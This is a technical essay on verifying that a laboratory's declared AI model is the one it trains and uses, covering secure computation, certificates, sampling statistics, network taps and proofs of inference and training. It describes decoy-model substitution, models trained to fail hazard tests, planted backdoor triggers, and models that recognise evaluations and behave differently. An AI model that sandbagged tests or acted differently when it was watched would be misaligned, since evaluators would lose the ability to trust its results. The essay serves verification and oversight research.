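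Two states could add independent computers, but they would have to agree on enough operators to ensure an honest majority. They could also use a two-party protocol, such as Zhang and colleagues' method. Dutta and colleagues cite work by Blanton and Jeong that adds certified inputs to a protocol that does not require an honest majority.

### From a table of 5,000 numbers to a language model

Dutta and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of 500 rows and 10 columns. With three parties, the computation took 33 seconds without authentication and 273 seconds with BBS+ signatures verified inside it. The distributed proof added only 5.7 seconds and 14.4 kilobytes of communication to the unauthenticated computation. With seven parties, the computation took 386 seconds without authentication and 3,645 seconds with signature verification inside it, while the distributed proof added 8.2 seconds.

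The proof's communication hardly grows with the data, but its running time grows quickly. For three parties and 10 columns, the added time rose from 18 seconds for 1,000 rows to 65 for 2,000 and 246 for 4,000, almost quadrupling each time the data doubled. Even if the time only doubled with each further doubling of the data, seven billion numbers would take about 500 days. A PS public key also contains one element for each number signed, so the authority's key would have seven billion elements.

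More recent systems check inputs against a hash or commitment. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) adds hash verification to a secure computation between data sellers and buyers, because a maliciously secure protocol does not remove the risks from the input data. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its protocol measures how much a seller's data would improve a buyer's model and checks that the seller enters the same data it will later hand over. Wang and colleagues report that their input check is a thousand times more efficient than earlier ones, and that valuing one batch of data on a large transformer takes about two hours.

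That is much closer to the scale of a model evaluation, but the check covers only the seller's data, not the buyer's model, which is the larger input. The protocol also needs a dealer, so rival states would have to find a third party that hands out random material beforehand, follows its instructions and does not collude with either side.

If the laboratory has already published a 32-byte commitment $c$ to its model, the inspector can certify the model with much less computation by signing $c$. The evaluator verifies the signature on an ordinary computer in well under a second. The protocol then only has to check that the model matches $c$, as it would without an inspector. Special signature schemes are still useful when the owner also needs to hide which of many signed records it is using, but a laboratory with one declared model doesn't need to hide this.

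### Rules that need no signature

Malozemoff gives the example of two parties averaging temperature readings, one of whom enters 1,000°C. Nobody needs a signed thermometer to reject that value. In joint work with Jonathan Katz and Xiao Wang, Malozemoff studied functions of the form

$$f(x, y) = \begin{cases} g(x, y) & \text{if } p_1(x) = 1 \text{ and } p_2(y) = 1 \\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

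where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are public predicates on the two inputs. A standard protocol would put the predicates into all 40 or so scrambled copies of the circuit. Katz, Malozemoff and Wang scramble each predicate only once. For the owner's predicate, the steps are as follows.

1. The owner commits to every bit of its input.
2. The evaluator scrambles a circuit for $p_1$ and sends it over. An oblivious transfer built on the commitments gives the owner the keys for the bits it committed to, and no others.
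3. The owner runs the circuit and obtains one of two output keys, which stand for yes and no. It commits to the key it obtained.
4. The evaluator opens the whole circuit, and the owner checks that it computes $p_1$ and nothing else.
5. The owner reveals its output key. If the key stands for yes, the parties go on to compute $g$ with the same committed bits.

A single copy is enough because the evaluator has no secret input to this circuit and can safely open all of it. The owner has to commit in step 3 because opening the circuit reveals both output keys. For the predicate part, Malozemoff calculates that this approach needs up to 56 times less computation and 80 times less communication than the standard protocol. The overall saving depends on the predicates' share of the work. With a fixed RSA-2048 check, the saving in computation fell below tenfold once inputs exceeded about ten million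 bits.

Baum solved the same problem independently in 2016. According to Zhang and colleagues, each party in Baum's solution evaluates its own predicate, and the joint computation includes a hash that reveals whether the party then entered different data.

Predicates can also restrict the evaluator's input, for instance by forbidding duplicate questions. Comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 questions takes 499,500 comparisons. Malozemoff points out that checking whether a list is in order takes less computation than sorting it. The evaluator can therefore sort its questions beforehand, so the predicate only has to check that each question comes strictly after the previous one. This takes 999 comparisons and rules out exact duplicates, but not questions that differ only slightly, such as in the placement of a comma.

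Current machine-learning systems use predicates to guard against sabotage. In *NOMAI* (2026), many users train a model together, each submitting a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights. A committee checks each gradient in private and can reject it if, for instance, its size exceeds a limit. The committee can also keep the limit secret, so that an attacker has to guess how large a change will pass. A gradient counts as correct exactly when it satisfies the predicate, so a harmful gradient within the limit still counts as correct.

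### Trying the rules on the laboratory's models

The two states could adopt rules of this kind for the model. Suppose $M_{80}$ scores 85 on a public benchmark of general ability and $M_{30}$, the early copy, scores 60. The laboratory has two other possible decoys. One is a file of random numbers. The other is a copy of $M_{80}$ that the laboratory has trained to get hazardous questions wrong. This copy scores 84 on the public benchmark and 30 on the hazard test.

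| Requirement | Random numbers | $M_{30}$ | Altered copy of $M_{80}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven billion weights | passes | passes | passes |
| Agreed architecture | passes | passes | passes |
| At least 70 on the public benchmark | fails | fails | passes |
| Inspector's signature on $M_{80}$ | fails | fails | fails |

The rules on size and architecture exclude none of the decoys, since the protocol could not run a model that broke them. The benchmark rule helps somewhat, because the laboratory can no longer enter any weak model it already has. It must produce one that is capable in general but poor on hazardous questions. That takes skill and computing time, and the model might still score higher on the secret test than the laboratory hoped. If the evaluator ran 1,000 benchmark questions inside the protocol at the 12.3 seconds per question that Rajore and colleagues measured, the rule would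 add about three and a half hours.

A public benchmark does little to prevent model substitution, because the laboratory knows the questions and, by Buchsbaum and colleagues' lemma, could in principle build a decoy model tailored to them. The evaluator could keep the pass mark secret, as in *NOMAI*, but a decoy that answered every public question correctly would still pass.

The benchmark rule also rejects honest laboratories. All 100 laboratories enter $M_{30}$, so the rule rejects the fifty that have no other model along with the fifty that secretly use $M_{80}$. The states could tolerate this if they had another procedure for weak models, but they could not tell from a rejection which laboratories had cheated. Lowering the pass mark to 55 would admit both groups.

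A rule for checking inputs defines a set of acceptable models. If that set contains both the real model and a decoy, the impossibility proof still applies within it. To exclude every decoy by its content alone, the rule would have to accept only one model, and the evaluator would need to know something specific to that model to write the rule.

A check can also reveal something about a secret model. Xue and colleagues count the outcome of every validity check as information the protocol is allowed to leak. If an evaluator could set a new pass mark for each run, it could find the laboratory's exact benchmark score, from 0 to 100, in at most seven runs by halving the range each time.

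### Who could certify a rival's model

A clinic can certify a patient's genome because it took the sample and sequenced it, leaving the patient no chance to replace the data. But a laboratory under examination produces its own model, and any outsider arrives later and sees what the laboratory chooses to present.

How much a certifier must see depends on what its signature is meant to certify. If the signature certifies only that the laboratory submitted a certain commitment on a certain date, the certifier does not need to see the model. To certify that a file achieves some score, it needs to run the file or take part in a private evaluation. To certify that the laboratory actually uses the file, it needs access to the machines that serve the model and to enough records to rule out a second model elsewhere. Only this last kind of certification would stop the laboratory from obtaining a certificate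 for $M_{30}$ while using $M_{80}$.

The laboratory's own government may have such access, but it shares the laboratory's interest in a false result. The evaluating state would be a reliable judge of evidence against the laboratory, but the laboratory will not give a rival free access to its data centre. The remaining candidates are a third country or an international body.

Secure computation was meant to make such a neutral party unnecessary, but a certifier needs less trust than a body that runs the whole test. It never has to see the questions, and it doesn't need a copy of the weights if its inspectors can watch the laboratory's machines compute the hash of the model in use and then sign that hash. The laboratory has to trust the inspectors not to steal anything during the visit, and the evaluator has to trust them not to sign the hash of a decoy model. One visit can support any number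 of later tests.

Requiring several signatures protects against corrupt inspectors. If each of five inspectors had an independent 10 per cent chance of taking a bribe, and a certificate needed three signatures, the laboratory would have less than a 1 per cent chance of bribing enough of them. The extra signatures offer much less protection against deception, because five honest inspectors will all sign if the laboratory shows them the same convincing decoy.

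Certificates also go out of date. Suppose an inspector certified in January that the laboratory was using $M_{30}$, and the laboratory switched to $M_{80}$ in April. In June the laboratory can still enter $M_{30}$ with a valid signature. The states would need to set an expiry date, and the inspectors would have to return whenever the laboratory changed its model.

### A jointly run signer or a chip

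Two states that could not agree on a certifier could run one together. *Decentralized Certificate Authorities* (2017) applies two-party computation to the authority itself, so that no single party holds the whole signing key. The circuit for one ordinary RSA signature would need 40 billion gates, but cryptographers have much simpler joint protocols for BBS+ that take only a few messages.

If the signing key is divided between the two states, neither can certify a model or forge the other's approval alone. But the evaluating state still has to decide whether to contribute its half of a signature. Some schemes let it sign a model that it cannot read, but it would learn nothing new by doing so. If it requires evidence before signing, it must still inspect the laboratory or trust somebody who has.

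A chip could also do the signing. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), protected hardware hashes the weights it has loaded and signs the hash, which others can compare with a commitment from the model's owner. This measurement replaces the inspector's judgement about what the machine loaded. The chip has to compute the hash itself, and Xue and colleagues warn against giving a protected module a command that authenticates whatever value the host computer submits, because a dishonest host could then get any value approved.

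Xue and colleagues say their design relocates trust rather than removing it. The states now have to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. If the vendor is suspect, they offer a second mode that withholds the important keys from the chip and relies on an established cryptographic protocol instead. That mode loses most of the speed advantage, and an untrusted chip's signature on a hash could not be relied on either.

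Even a perfect chip can attest only to what it loads. The laboratory could load $M_{30}$ into the chip, get a genuine signature for it, and keep running $M_{80}$ on ordinary machines.

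## Why the committed model must be tested on fresh data

Suppose the two states can make sure that the laboratory declares the model it really uses. The laboratory commits to one model in January, runs that model for all its users and enters it in June. But the previous December, it had obtained the evaluator's test $T$ and trained the model to get those questions wrong. This model, $M_T$, scores 30 on the test and 80 on other questions of the same kind.

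In June the commitment opens, the protocol runs correctly, and both sides receive "below". The laboratory has not substituted its model, but the result misleads the evaluator as badly as a decoy model would have.

### Three claims about a result

An evaluator that receives "below" would like to conclude three separate things.

- *The computation was correct.* The verdict follows from the model that the owner entered and the questions that the evaluator entered. Malicious security guarantees this.
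- *The model was the declared one.* This follows from the binding property of the commitment.
- *The result holds for other questions.* The model would get about the same score on questions of this kind that were not in the test. No cryptographic property guarantees this.

For $M_T$, the computation was correct and the model was the declared one, but the result does not hold for other questions.

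A proof that a computation was done correctly does not show how a model behaves in general. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, describes a system that lets the owner of a language model prove a claimed result for committed weights on a public set of texts. The proof shows that the owner used the committed weights and did the calculation correctly, but it does not show how the model would do on texts its owner had never seen.

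### What a certificate should guarantee

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) treats this gap formally. In its setting, a model provider that may cheat in any way wants to convince an auditor that its secret model meets some requirement. In one example, an insurance company's model approves or denies claims. The auditor wants the model to be accurate, but the company saves money whenever it denies a claim. The provider commits to the model and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model meets the requirement on the auditor's data. Unlike in a two-sided secure computation, the provider sees that data.

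The standard definition of a sound proof covers one fixed statement, which here includes the audit data. A sound proof therefore establishes only that the model passes on that data. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could pass an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy but score under 30 per cent on fresh samples. They also showed that six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this. They do not regard the cryptography in those schemes as broken, since each proof is valid for the data it covers.

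Their own definition refers to the underlying distribution, meaning the whole population of questions from which the auditor draws its sample. Let $e(M)$ be the model's average error rate over that population, and let $t$ be the highest rate the auditor will accept. The auditor sees only the error rate on $n$ questions, which will differ somewhat from $e(M)$, so the protocol passes any model whose observed rate is at most $t + \delta$, for some small allowance $\delta$. The definition then requires two things, each with a small probability of failure:

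$$e(M) \le t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model passes}, \qquad\qquad e(M) > t + 2\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model fails}.$$

If $t$ is 5 per cent and $\delta$ is 2 points, an honest provider whose model has an error rate of 5 per cent will almost certainly pass, and a model with an error rate above 9 per cent will almost certainly fail, whatever its provider does. Models in between may pass or fail. With 10,000 questions, wrongly failing the first model and wrongly passing the second each have a probability below one in 1,000. The definition also requires the commitment to be binding and the audit to reveal nothing about the model except that it meets the requirement.

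Some schemes instead certify a model relative to its training data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) does this for parties that distrust each other, but it explicitly excludes owners that forge the data or choose it freely, as a laboratory that wanted a false result would.

### Commit first, then draw the questions

Luck and colleagues meet their definition with a template they call commit-sample-prove. The auditor draws its questions at random only after the provider has committed to its model, and the provider then proves that the committed model passes on those questions. The template works with any sound proof system and any binding commitment. Some of the exposed schemes become secure once they follow this order, with no change to their cryptography.

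The security proof runs a cheating provider's program twice from the moment of the commitment, with different questions each time. Because the commitment is binding, the provider must use the same model in both runs. That model has then passed a test drawn after it was fixed, which a bad model rarely does.

In the evaluation between the two states, the steps would be as follows.

1. Both sides agree on the subject of the test, the number of questions and the pass mark.
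2. The laboratory publishes its commitment $c$.
3. The evaluator draws its questions and publishes a commitment to them.
4. The secure computation checks both inputs against their commitments and returns the verdict.

An evaluator could instead write the questions in December and keep them secret until June. The test would be just as good if they stayed secret, but the laboratory's state has intelligence services that could steal them. Waiting until February to write the questions prevents anyone from stealing them before then.

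To show that it has not filled the test with easy arithmetic, the evaluator can write a pool of 5,000 questions after it receives $c$ and commit to the whole pool. The two sides then generate random numbers together and use them to pick 1,000 questions for the test and another 100 for the laboratory to read. If even 5 per cent of the pool were off topic, the chance that all 100 were on topic would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. The laboratory learns 100 questions, but it can no longer change its model.

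Kang and colleagues' scheme, one of those that Luck and colleagues found sound, adds deposits to this order. The provider commits to its model, the client commits to its test set, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy.

### How many questions the evaluator needs

Once the model is fixed, ordinary statistics apply. Let the true score $\mu$ be the model's average over the whole population of questions, with each answer earning between 0 and 1, and let $\hat\mu$ be its average on $n$ questions drawn independently. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap between the two:

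$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we want this probability to be at most $\delta$ (now a probability, not the allowance above), we set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 questions and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives a margin of $\sqrt{5.298/2000} \approx 0.051$, so the evaluator can be 99 per cent sure that the observed score is within about 5.1 points of the true one. The inequality is slightly loose, and the margin is about 4 points if every answer is either right or wrong.

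Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. With 10,000 questions the margin falls to 1.6 points, but at the 12.3 seconds per question that Rajore and colleagues measured, the test would take 34 hours instead of 3.4. The questions also need to be independent. If the evaluator writes 100 scenarios and makes ten nearly identical questions from each, the margin may be closer to the 16 points for a test with 100 questions.

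The two states must also decide who bears the remaining uncertainty. If the evaluator wants to be 99 per cent sure that a model it clears has a true score below 50, the function should return "below" only for observed scores of 44 or less. An honest laboratory whose model has a true score of 47 would then probably face restrictions.

The inequality holds for a model of any size or design, whatever its owner's motives, provided that neither the model nor the draw depends on the other. If a model is fixed before the draw and its true score is 80, its chance of scoring 50 or less on 1,000 questions is at most $e^{-180}$.

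### When the owner already knows the questions

$M_T$ has a true score of 80 but scored 30 on the test. For a model fixed before the test data are randomly drawn, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a 50-point gap at no more than $2e^{-500}$. This bound does not apply to $M_T$, because the laboratory fixed the model after seeing the test data and so did not need luck to produce the gap.

An evaluator has to assume that owners know every public question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some recent base models (models that have completed only the first stage of training) reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that leaked test data mostly raised the scores of 47 public models together, so their rankings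 rarely changed. The inflation still matters to an evaluator who uses a pass mark, because passing depends on the score itself.

A recent publication date does not by itself make a test set clean either, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes. A new question may closely follow one in an old textbook, while a question kept secret for ten years is still fresh. In the pilot with Google DeepMind's model, Trask and colleagues used prompts from a reserve that suppliers had written under strict non-disclosure terms and that no model had ever processed.

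### Using secret questions again

Good test questions are expensive to produce, so an evaluator will want to reuse them. In a zero-knowledge audit, the provider sees the questions, which makes them useless for testing its later models. Luck and colleagues suggest regularly collecting new data or using secure computation to keep the questions hidden. Hidden questions can be reused for longer, but every result still reveals something about them.

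*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning contests, where participants submit one model after another and see a score each time. If the owner fixes $k$ models before the draw, the chance that any model's test score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. A laboratory that declared 100 models at the start would widen the margin only from 5.1 points to 7.0. But if it builds each model after seeing the scores of the earlier ones, the later models depend on the test questions and this bound no longer applies.

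Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit the damage by counting bits. If the owner has learned $k$ bits about the questions, there are at most $2^k$ different things it could have learned, and so at most $2^k$ models it might enter next. The probability of a misleading result therefore grows by a factor of at most $2^k$, and the margin becomes

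$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta) + k\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

The table applies this to a test of 1,000 questions, again with $\delta = 0.01$.

| What the owner has learned from earlier runs | Bits, at most | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.1 |
| Ten verdicts of "above" or "below" | 10 | 7.8 |
| Ten exact scores | 100 | 19.3 |
| A hundred exact scores | 997 | 59 |

These are worst cases, and an owner would find it hard to exploit every bit so fully. Even in the worst case, an evaluator that releases only one-word verdicts could reuse the same questions about a hundred times before the margin grew as wide as it would after releasing ten exact scores.

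Blum and Hardt's own remedy is also to release less information. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old one. The possible error then grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, far more slowly than the square-root growth on an ordinary leaderboard.

These calculations assume that the owner learns nothing except the agreed output. An owner that could read its model's answers would learn much more, because an answer usually reveals the question. In the pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which ran the test, therefore handled encryption and decryption for both the prompts and the outputs.

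### Behaviour that a random sample misses

Hoeffding's inequality concerns an average, and a dangerous behaviour can be too rare to noticeably affect that average. Suppose a model gives dangerous help only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in a million does. A test of 1,000 random prompts has about a one in 1,000 chance of including the phrase. The evaluator would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once, which would take about 14 months at 12.3 seconds per prompt.

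A planted trigger phrase will probably be one that never occurs by accident. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can hide a trigger in it that no efficient test of its answers will find. An evaluator can add questions aimed at particular suspicions, but these are not a random sample, and the margin of error does not cover problems the evaluator failed to suspect.

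### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of three commercial developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

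Fresh questions do not prevent a model from behaving differently on tests, because it can detect the style of a test even when every question is new. The score would then be accurate for prompts that look like tests but might be badly wrong for all other prompts.

The evidence that models act on such suspicions is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others, but the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which researchers deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. The second study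 is more worrying here, because a laboratory that wants a low score could train its model the same way.

Some evaluators already withhold a verdict because of this problem. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its studies of deceptive behaviour in AI models, records that in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *A Calibrated Instrument* appears to mention the same case, saying that an outside evaluator declined because the model seemed to recognise the test.

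Models are less likely to recognise a test when its questions come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with one of OpenAI's models, cut each off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. The newer model suspected a test about as rarely as models do in actual use. The method also predicted behaviour better than a standard set of difficult prompts. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. Its estimates could still be far from the real rate, as with one misbehaviour that it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but that occurred in 35.2.

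OpenAI could do this because it holds records of its users' conversations. In an evaluation between rival states, the laboratory would hold those records and could select or invent them, which would let it choose what its model is tested on. Williams and colleagues also got useful, though weaker, predictions from a public collection of conversations, but a laboratory can read a public collection before it commits to a model.

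## Tying the declared model to the one trained and used

Suppose the laboratory declares the decoy $M_{30}$ in January, passes the June test with it and uses $M_{80}$ throughout. The evaluator can catch the substitution only with evidence from the places where the laboratory trains and runs its models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts such evidence by the claim it supports. A state first declares its AI data centres and how it uses them. An inspector then checks four claims.

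| Claim | Possible evidence | How the laboratory could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training and use happened as declared | Recomputed answers, proofs, reports signed by chips | Report $M_{30}$ but run $M_{80}$ |
| Declared models have the required properties | A private evaluation | Train the model on stolen test questions |
| Declared machines did no other large-scale work | Network records, power measurements | Run $M_{80}$ on them at night without reporting it |
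| No large undeclared clusters exist | Chip tracking, whistleblowers, intelligence | Run $M_{80}$ in a hidden building |

If all four claims are true, the state cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, which here means using thousands of AI chips for several months. The June evaluation supports only the claim about the model's properties.

### Recomputing a random sample of answers

If the laboratory reports that an answer came from $M_{30}$, the evaluator can have $M_{30}$ run on the same prompt and check whether the answer matches. This is hard to do without showing the evaluator the weights or the users' messages. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a way for two rival states to do it. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the design is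 a working draft.

1. A glass splitter copies the light in each fibre that connects a group of servers to the outside. A small device called a network tap hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the evaluator.
2. The laboratory stores the traffic itself, along with a list that matches the hashes to answers and names the model behind each answer.
3. Later, the evaluator picks some of the hashes at random.
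4. The laboratory feeds the matching prompts, answers and weights into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. These computers check the data against the hashes and the weights against the January commitment. They run the prompts again, compare the answers and release a short verdict.

The evaluator holds the hashes before the laboratory learns which ones it will pick, so the laboratory cannot replace the awkward answers afterwards.

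Neither state has to trust the other's chips, because at least three computers do the checking in parallel. Each state trusts one of them, a third party trusts another, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. More glass splitters let both states see everything that leaves. The splitters contain no electronics, so they are easy to inspect. If a state's most trusted computer is too simple to run a large model, it can send the prompt to an untrusted fast chip but withhold the laboratory's claimed answer, so the chip cannot copy it.

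Let $p$ be the share of answers that came from another model and $n$ the number of answers checked. The chance of finding at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 1 per cent of answers came from another model, checking 300 answers at random would catch at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent.

| Answers checked | Chance of detection if 1% are from another model | Chance of detection if 0.1% are |
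|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of answers does not appear in the formula, so a busy data centre needs no more checks than a quiet one. A laboratory that used $M_{80}$ for everybody would probably fail the first check. If $M_{80}$ served only a few officials and produced one answer in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one of its answers.

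The formula assumes that a check always detects an answer from the wrong model, but $M_{30}$ and $M_{80}$ might both answer a simple question with "yes". If the checks detected only half of the wrong model's answers, 300 of them would detect a 1 per cent substitution with probability $1 - 0.995^{300}$, or about 78 per cent. Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of some of the model's intermediate results, which can differ between two models even when their answers agree.

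The answers also have to pass through the tap. A laboratory might send some out by radio or along the power lines instead. Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would severely restrict a secret commercial service. But a channel of one kilobit per second can carry about 20 words of plain text per second, or 1.8 million words a day, which could be enough for a small government office.

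### Rounding errors and false alarms

An honest answer can fail the comparison because of small rounding differences. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. On an AI chip, the order depends partly on how many prompts the chip is processing at once.

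Cankaya's solution is to record everything that determines the order of addition: the type of chip, the exact weights in the format used, how the laboratory divides the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of prompts processed together. Only the number of prompts changes from moment to moment, and it is easy to log. A different type of computer can then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, with software not yet optimised for speed. It is uncertain how slow the method would be on a large model. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead of emulating AI chips at roughly 10,000 times the original computation, though emulating a whole chip is presumably harder than reproducing its order of addition.

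The evaluator could instead tolerate small numerical differences. It could still tell $M_{30}$ from $M_{80}$ because their answers differ widely, but it might accept a lightly retrained copy of the declared model.

Hardware faults cause mismatches too, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. If one honest answer in 1,000 failed its check for this reason, an honest laboratory facing 300 checks a day would have about 110 false alarms a year. The agreement would not last long if the evaluator treated each one as a violation, but dismissing every mismatch as a fault would give a dishonest laboratory an excuse.

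The evaluator can wait for several mismatches before it accuses anyone. If it requires three in 300 checks, it would accuse an honest laboratory in about 0.4 per cent of rounds, but would catch a 1 per cent substitution only 64 per cent of the time. With 1,000 checks and a threshold of five, it would still accuse an honest laboratory in about 0.4 per cent of rounds, but would catch the substitution more than 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume that faults occur independently, which would not be true of faults caused by a bad batch of chips.

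Cankaya wants the states to learn through testing what usually causes false alarms, and to agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. A laboratory that cannot produce the data behind a hash, or produces data with a different hash, has failed the check outright, so less investigation is needed.

### Proofs that an answer came from the committed weights

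The laboratory could do without the sealed room if it proved in zero knowledge that each sampled answer came from the committed weights. Such proofs exist for language models, but they are slow to produce. According to Cankaya, the zkLLM system needs 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, so one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day.

That may be enough, because the evaluator checks only a sample of answers. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day and reserves 100 chips for proofs. Those chips produce about 11,000 proofs a day, or one for every 1.6 million requests. If all the proofs succeed, the evaluator can be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's answers broke the rules. However, zkLLM proves a calculation in whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions, so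 the proved answer may differ slightly from the one the user received.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, produce proofs much faster by checking only a small part of each calculation. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. The value $a_j$ of a neuron depends on the values $a_i$ of the neurons that feed into it:

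$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The owner has already published a commitment to the weights. The proof then works as follows.

1. The owner runs the model and commits to the value of every neuron.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer. The owner opens its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
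3. The verifier checks the equation for that neuron.
4. It picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and repeats the check, moving back one layer at a time until it reaches the prompt.

If the laboratory answered with $M_{80}$, its neuron values would fit the weights of $M_{80}$. The verifier checks them against the committed weights of $M_{30}$, so at least one sum along the path should be wrong. Checking one random neuron would be much less reliable, because two models often have similar values in their early layers and diverge only later.

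The table compares the two kinds of proof for Llama-2-7B.

| | zkLLM | Anchuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 388 seconds | about 6 milliseconds |
| Time to verify | 2.4 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| Size | 183 kilobytes | 3.4 megabytes |
| Part of the calculation checked | all of it | one random path |
| Keeps the weights secret | yes | no |

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the method could distinguish the base version of Llama-2-7B from a version trained further for chat, even though their weights differ by only about 5 per cent on average. On 25 pieces of text, every path they tried showed a measurable difference, which was small in the early layers and largest in the last.

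They call this guarantee other-model soundness. It covers an owner that runs a different model and commits to the values that model actually produced. A more determined owner could run $M_{80}$ and then invent neuron values that fit the weights of $M_{30}$. Anchuri and colleagues used an automated search to try to forge such values for the chat model, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. This is good evidence that the methods they tried don't work, but it does not rule out better ones.

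Full soundness, which remains an open problem for language models, would also cover an owner that invents both the answer and the neuron values. Such an owner could put the whole falsehood in one neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching that neuron. The verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it. At 3.4 megabytes per path, the proof would be about three times the size of the model.

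The openings also disclose weights. By a rough count, each proof reveals 800,000 of the seven billion, so about 9,000 proofs that each opened different weights would reveal the entire model. Rival states would have to run the check inside the sealed room or wait for a zero-knowledge version, which Anchuri and colleagues expect would still be much faster than existing systems.

Someone also has to ask for the proof. A customer might ask because it wants the model it paid for, but officials who secretly use $M_{80}$ are getting the model they want, so they will not complain. The evaluator still needs the tap to find out that these officials are receiving answers at all.

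### Proofs that the weights came from a declared training run

Records of training can show where a model came from. An evaluator could rerun parts of the training on trusted machines, starting from a set of weights the laboratory saved during training, and check that the result roughly matches the next saved set. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an owner might be able to fake records of training it never did, so the evaluator would need further tests to detect fakes.

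*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a design that uses zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. The design covers pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

1. Before training, the laboratory publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the data and the starting weights $W_0$.
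2. The auditor picks random items from the committed data. The laboratory performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure.
3. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every step and link the hashes in a chain. Network taps separately hash the messages between servers, so that the laboratory cannot invent a whole run on paper.
4. The auditor picks steps at random. For each one, the laboratory repeats the calculation and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct and match the published hashes.

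The auditor checks 4,605 numbers in a set of results. If at least 1 per cent of the set is wrong, the chance that every checked number is right is $0.99^{4605}$, or less than one in $10^{20}$. The proofs can also carry a running total, such as the number of operations so far, and show that it has not exceeded an agreed limit.

Such a record would make one of the laboratory's decoys much less convincing. If $M_{30}$ is an early copy of $M_{80}$, the chain would show that training continued after $M_{30}$. To present $M_{30}$ as the finished model, the laboratory would have to end the chain there and hide the later training.

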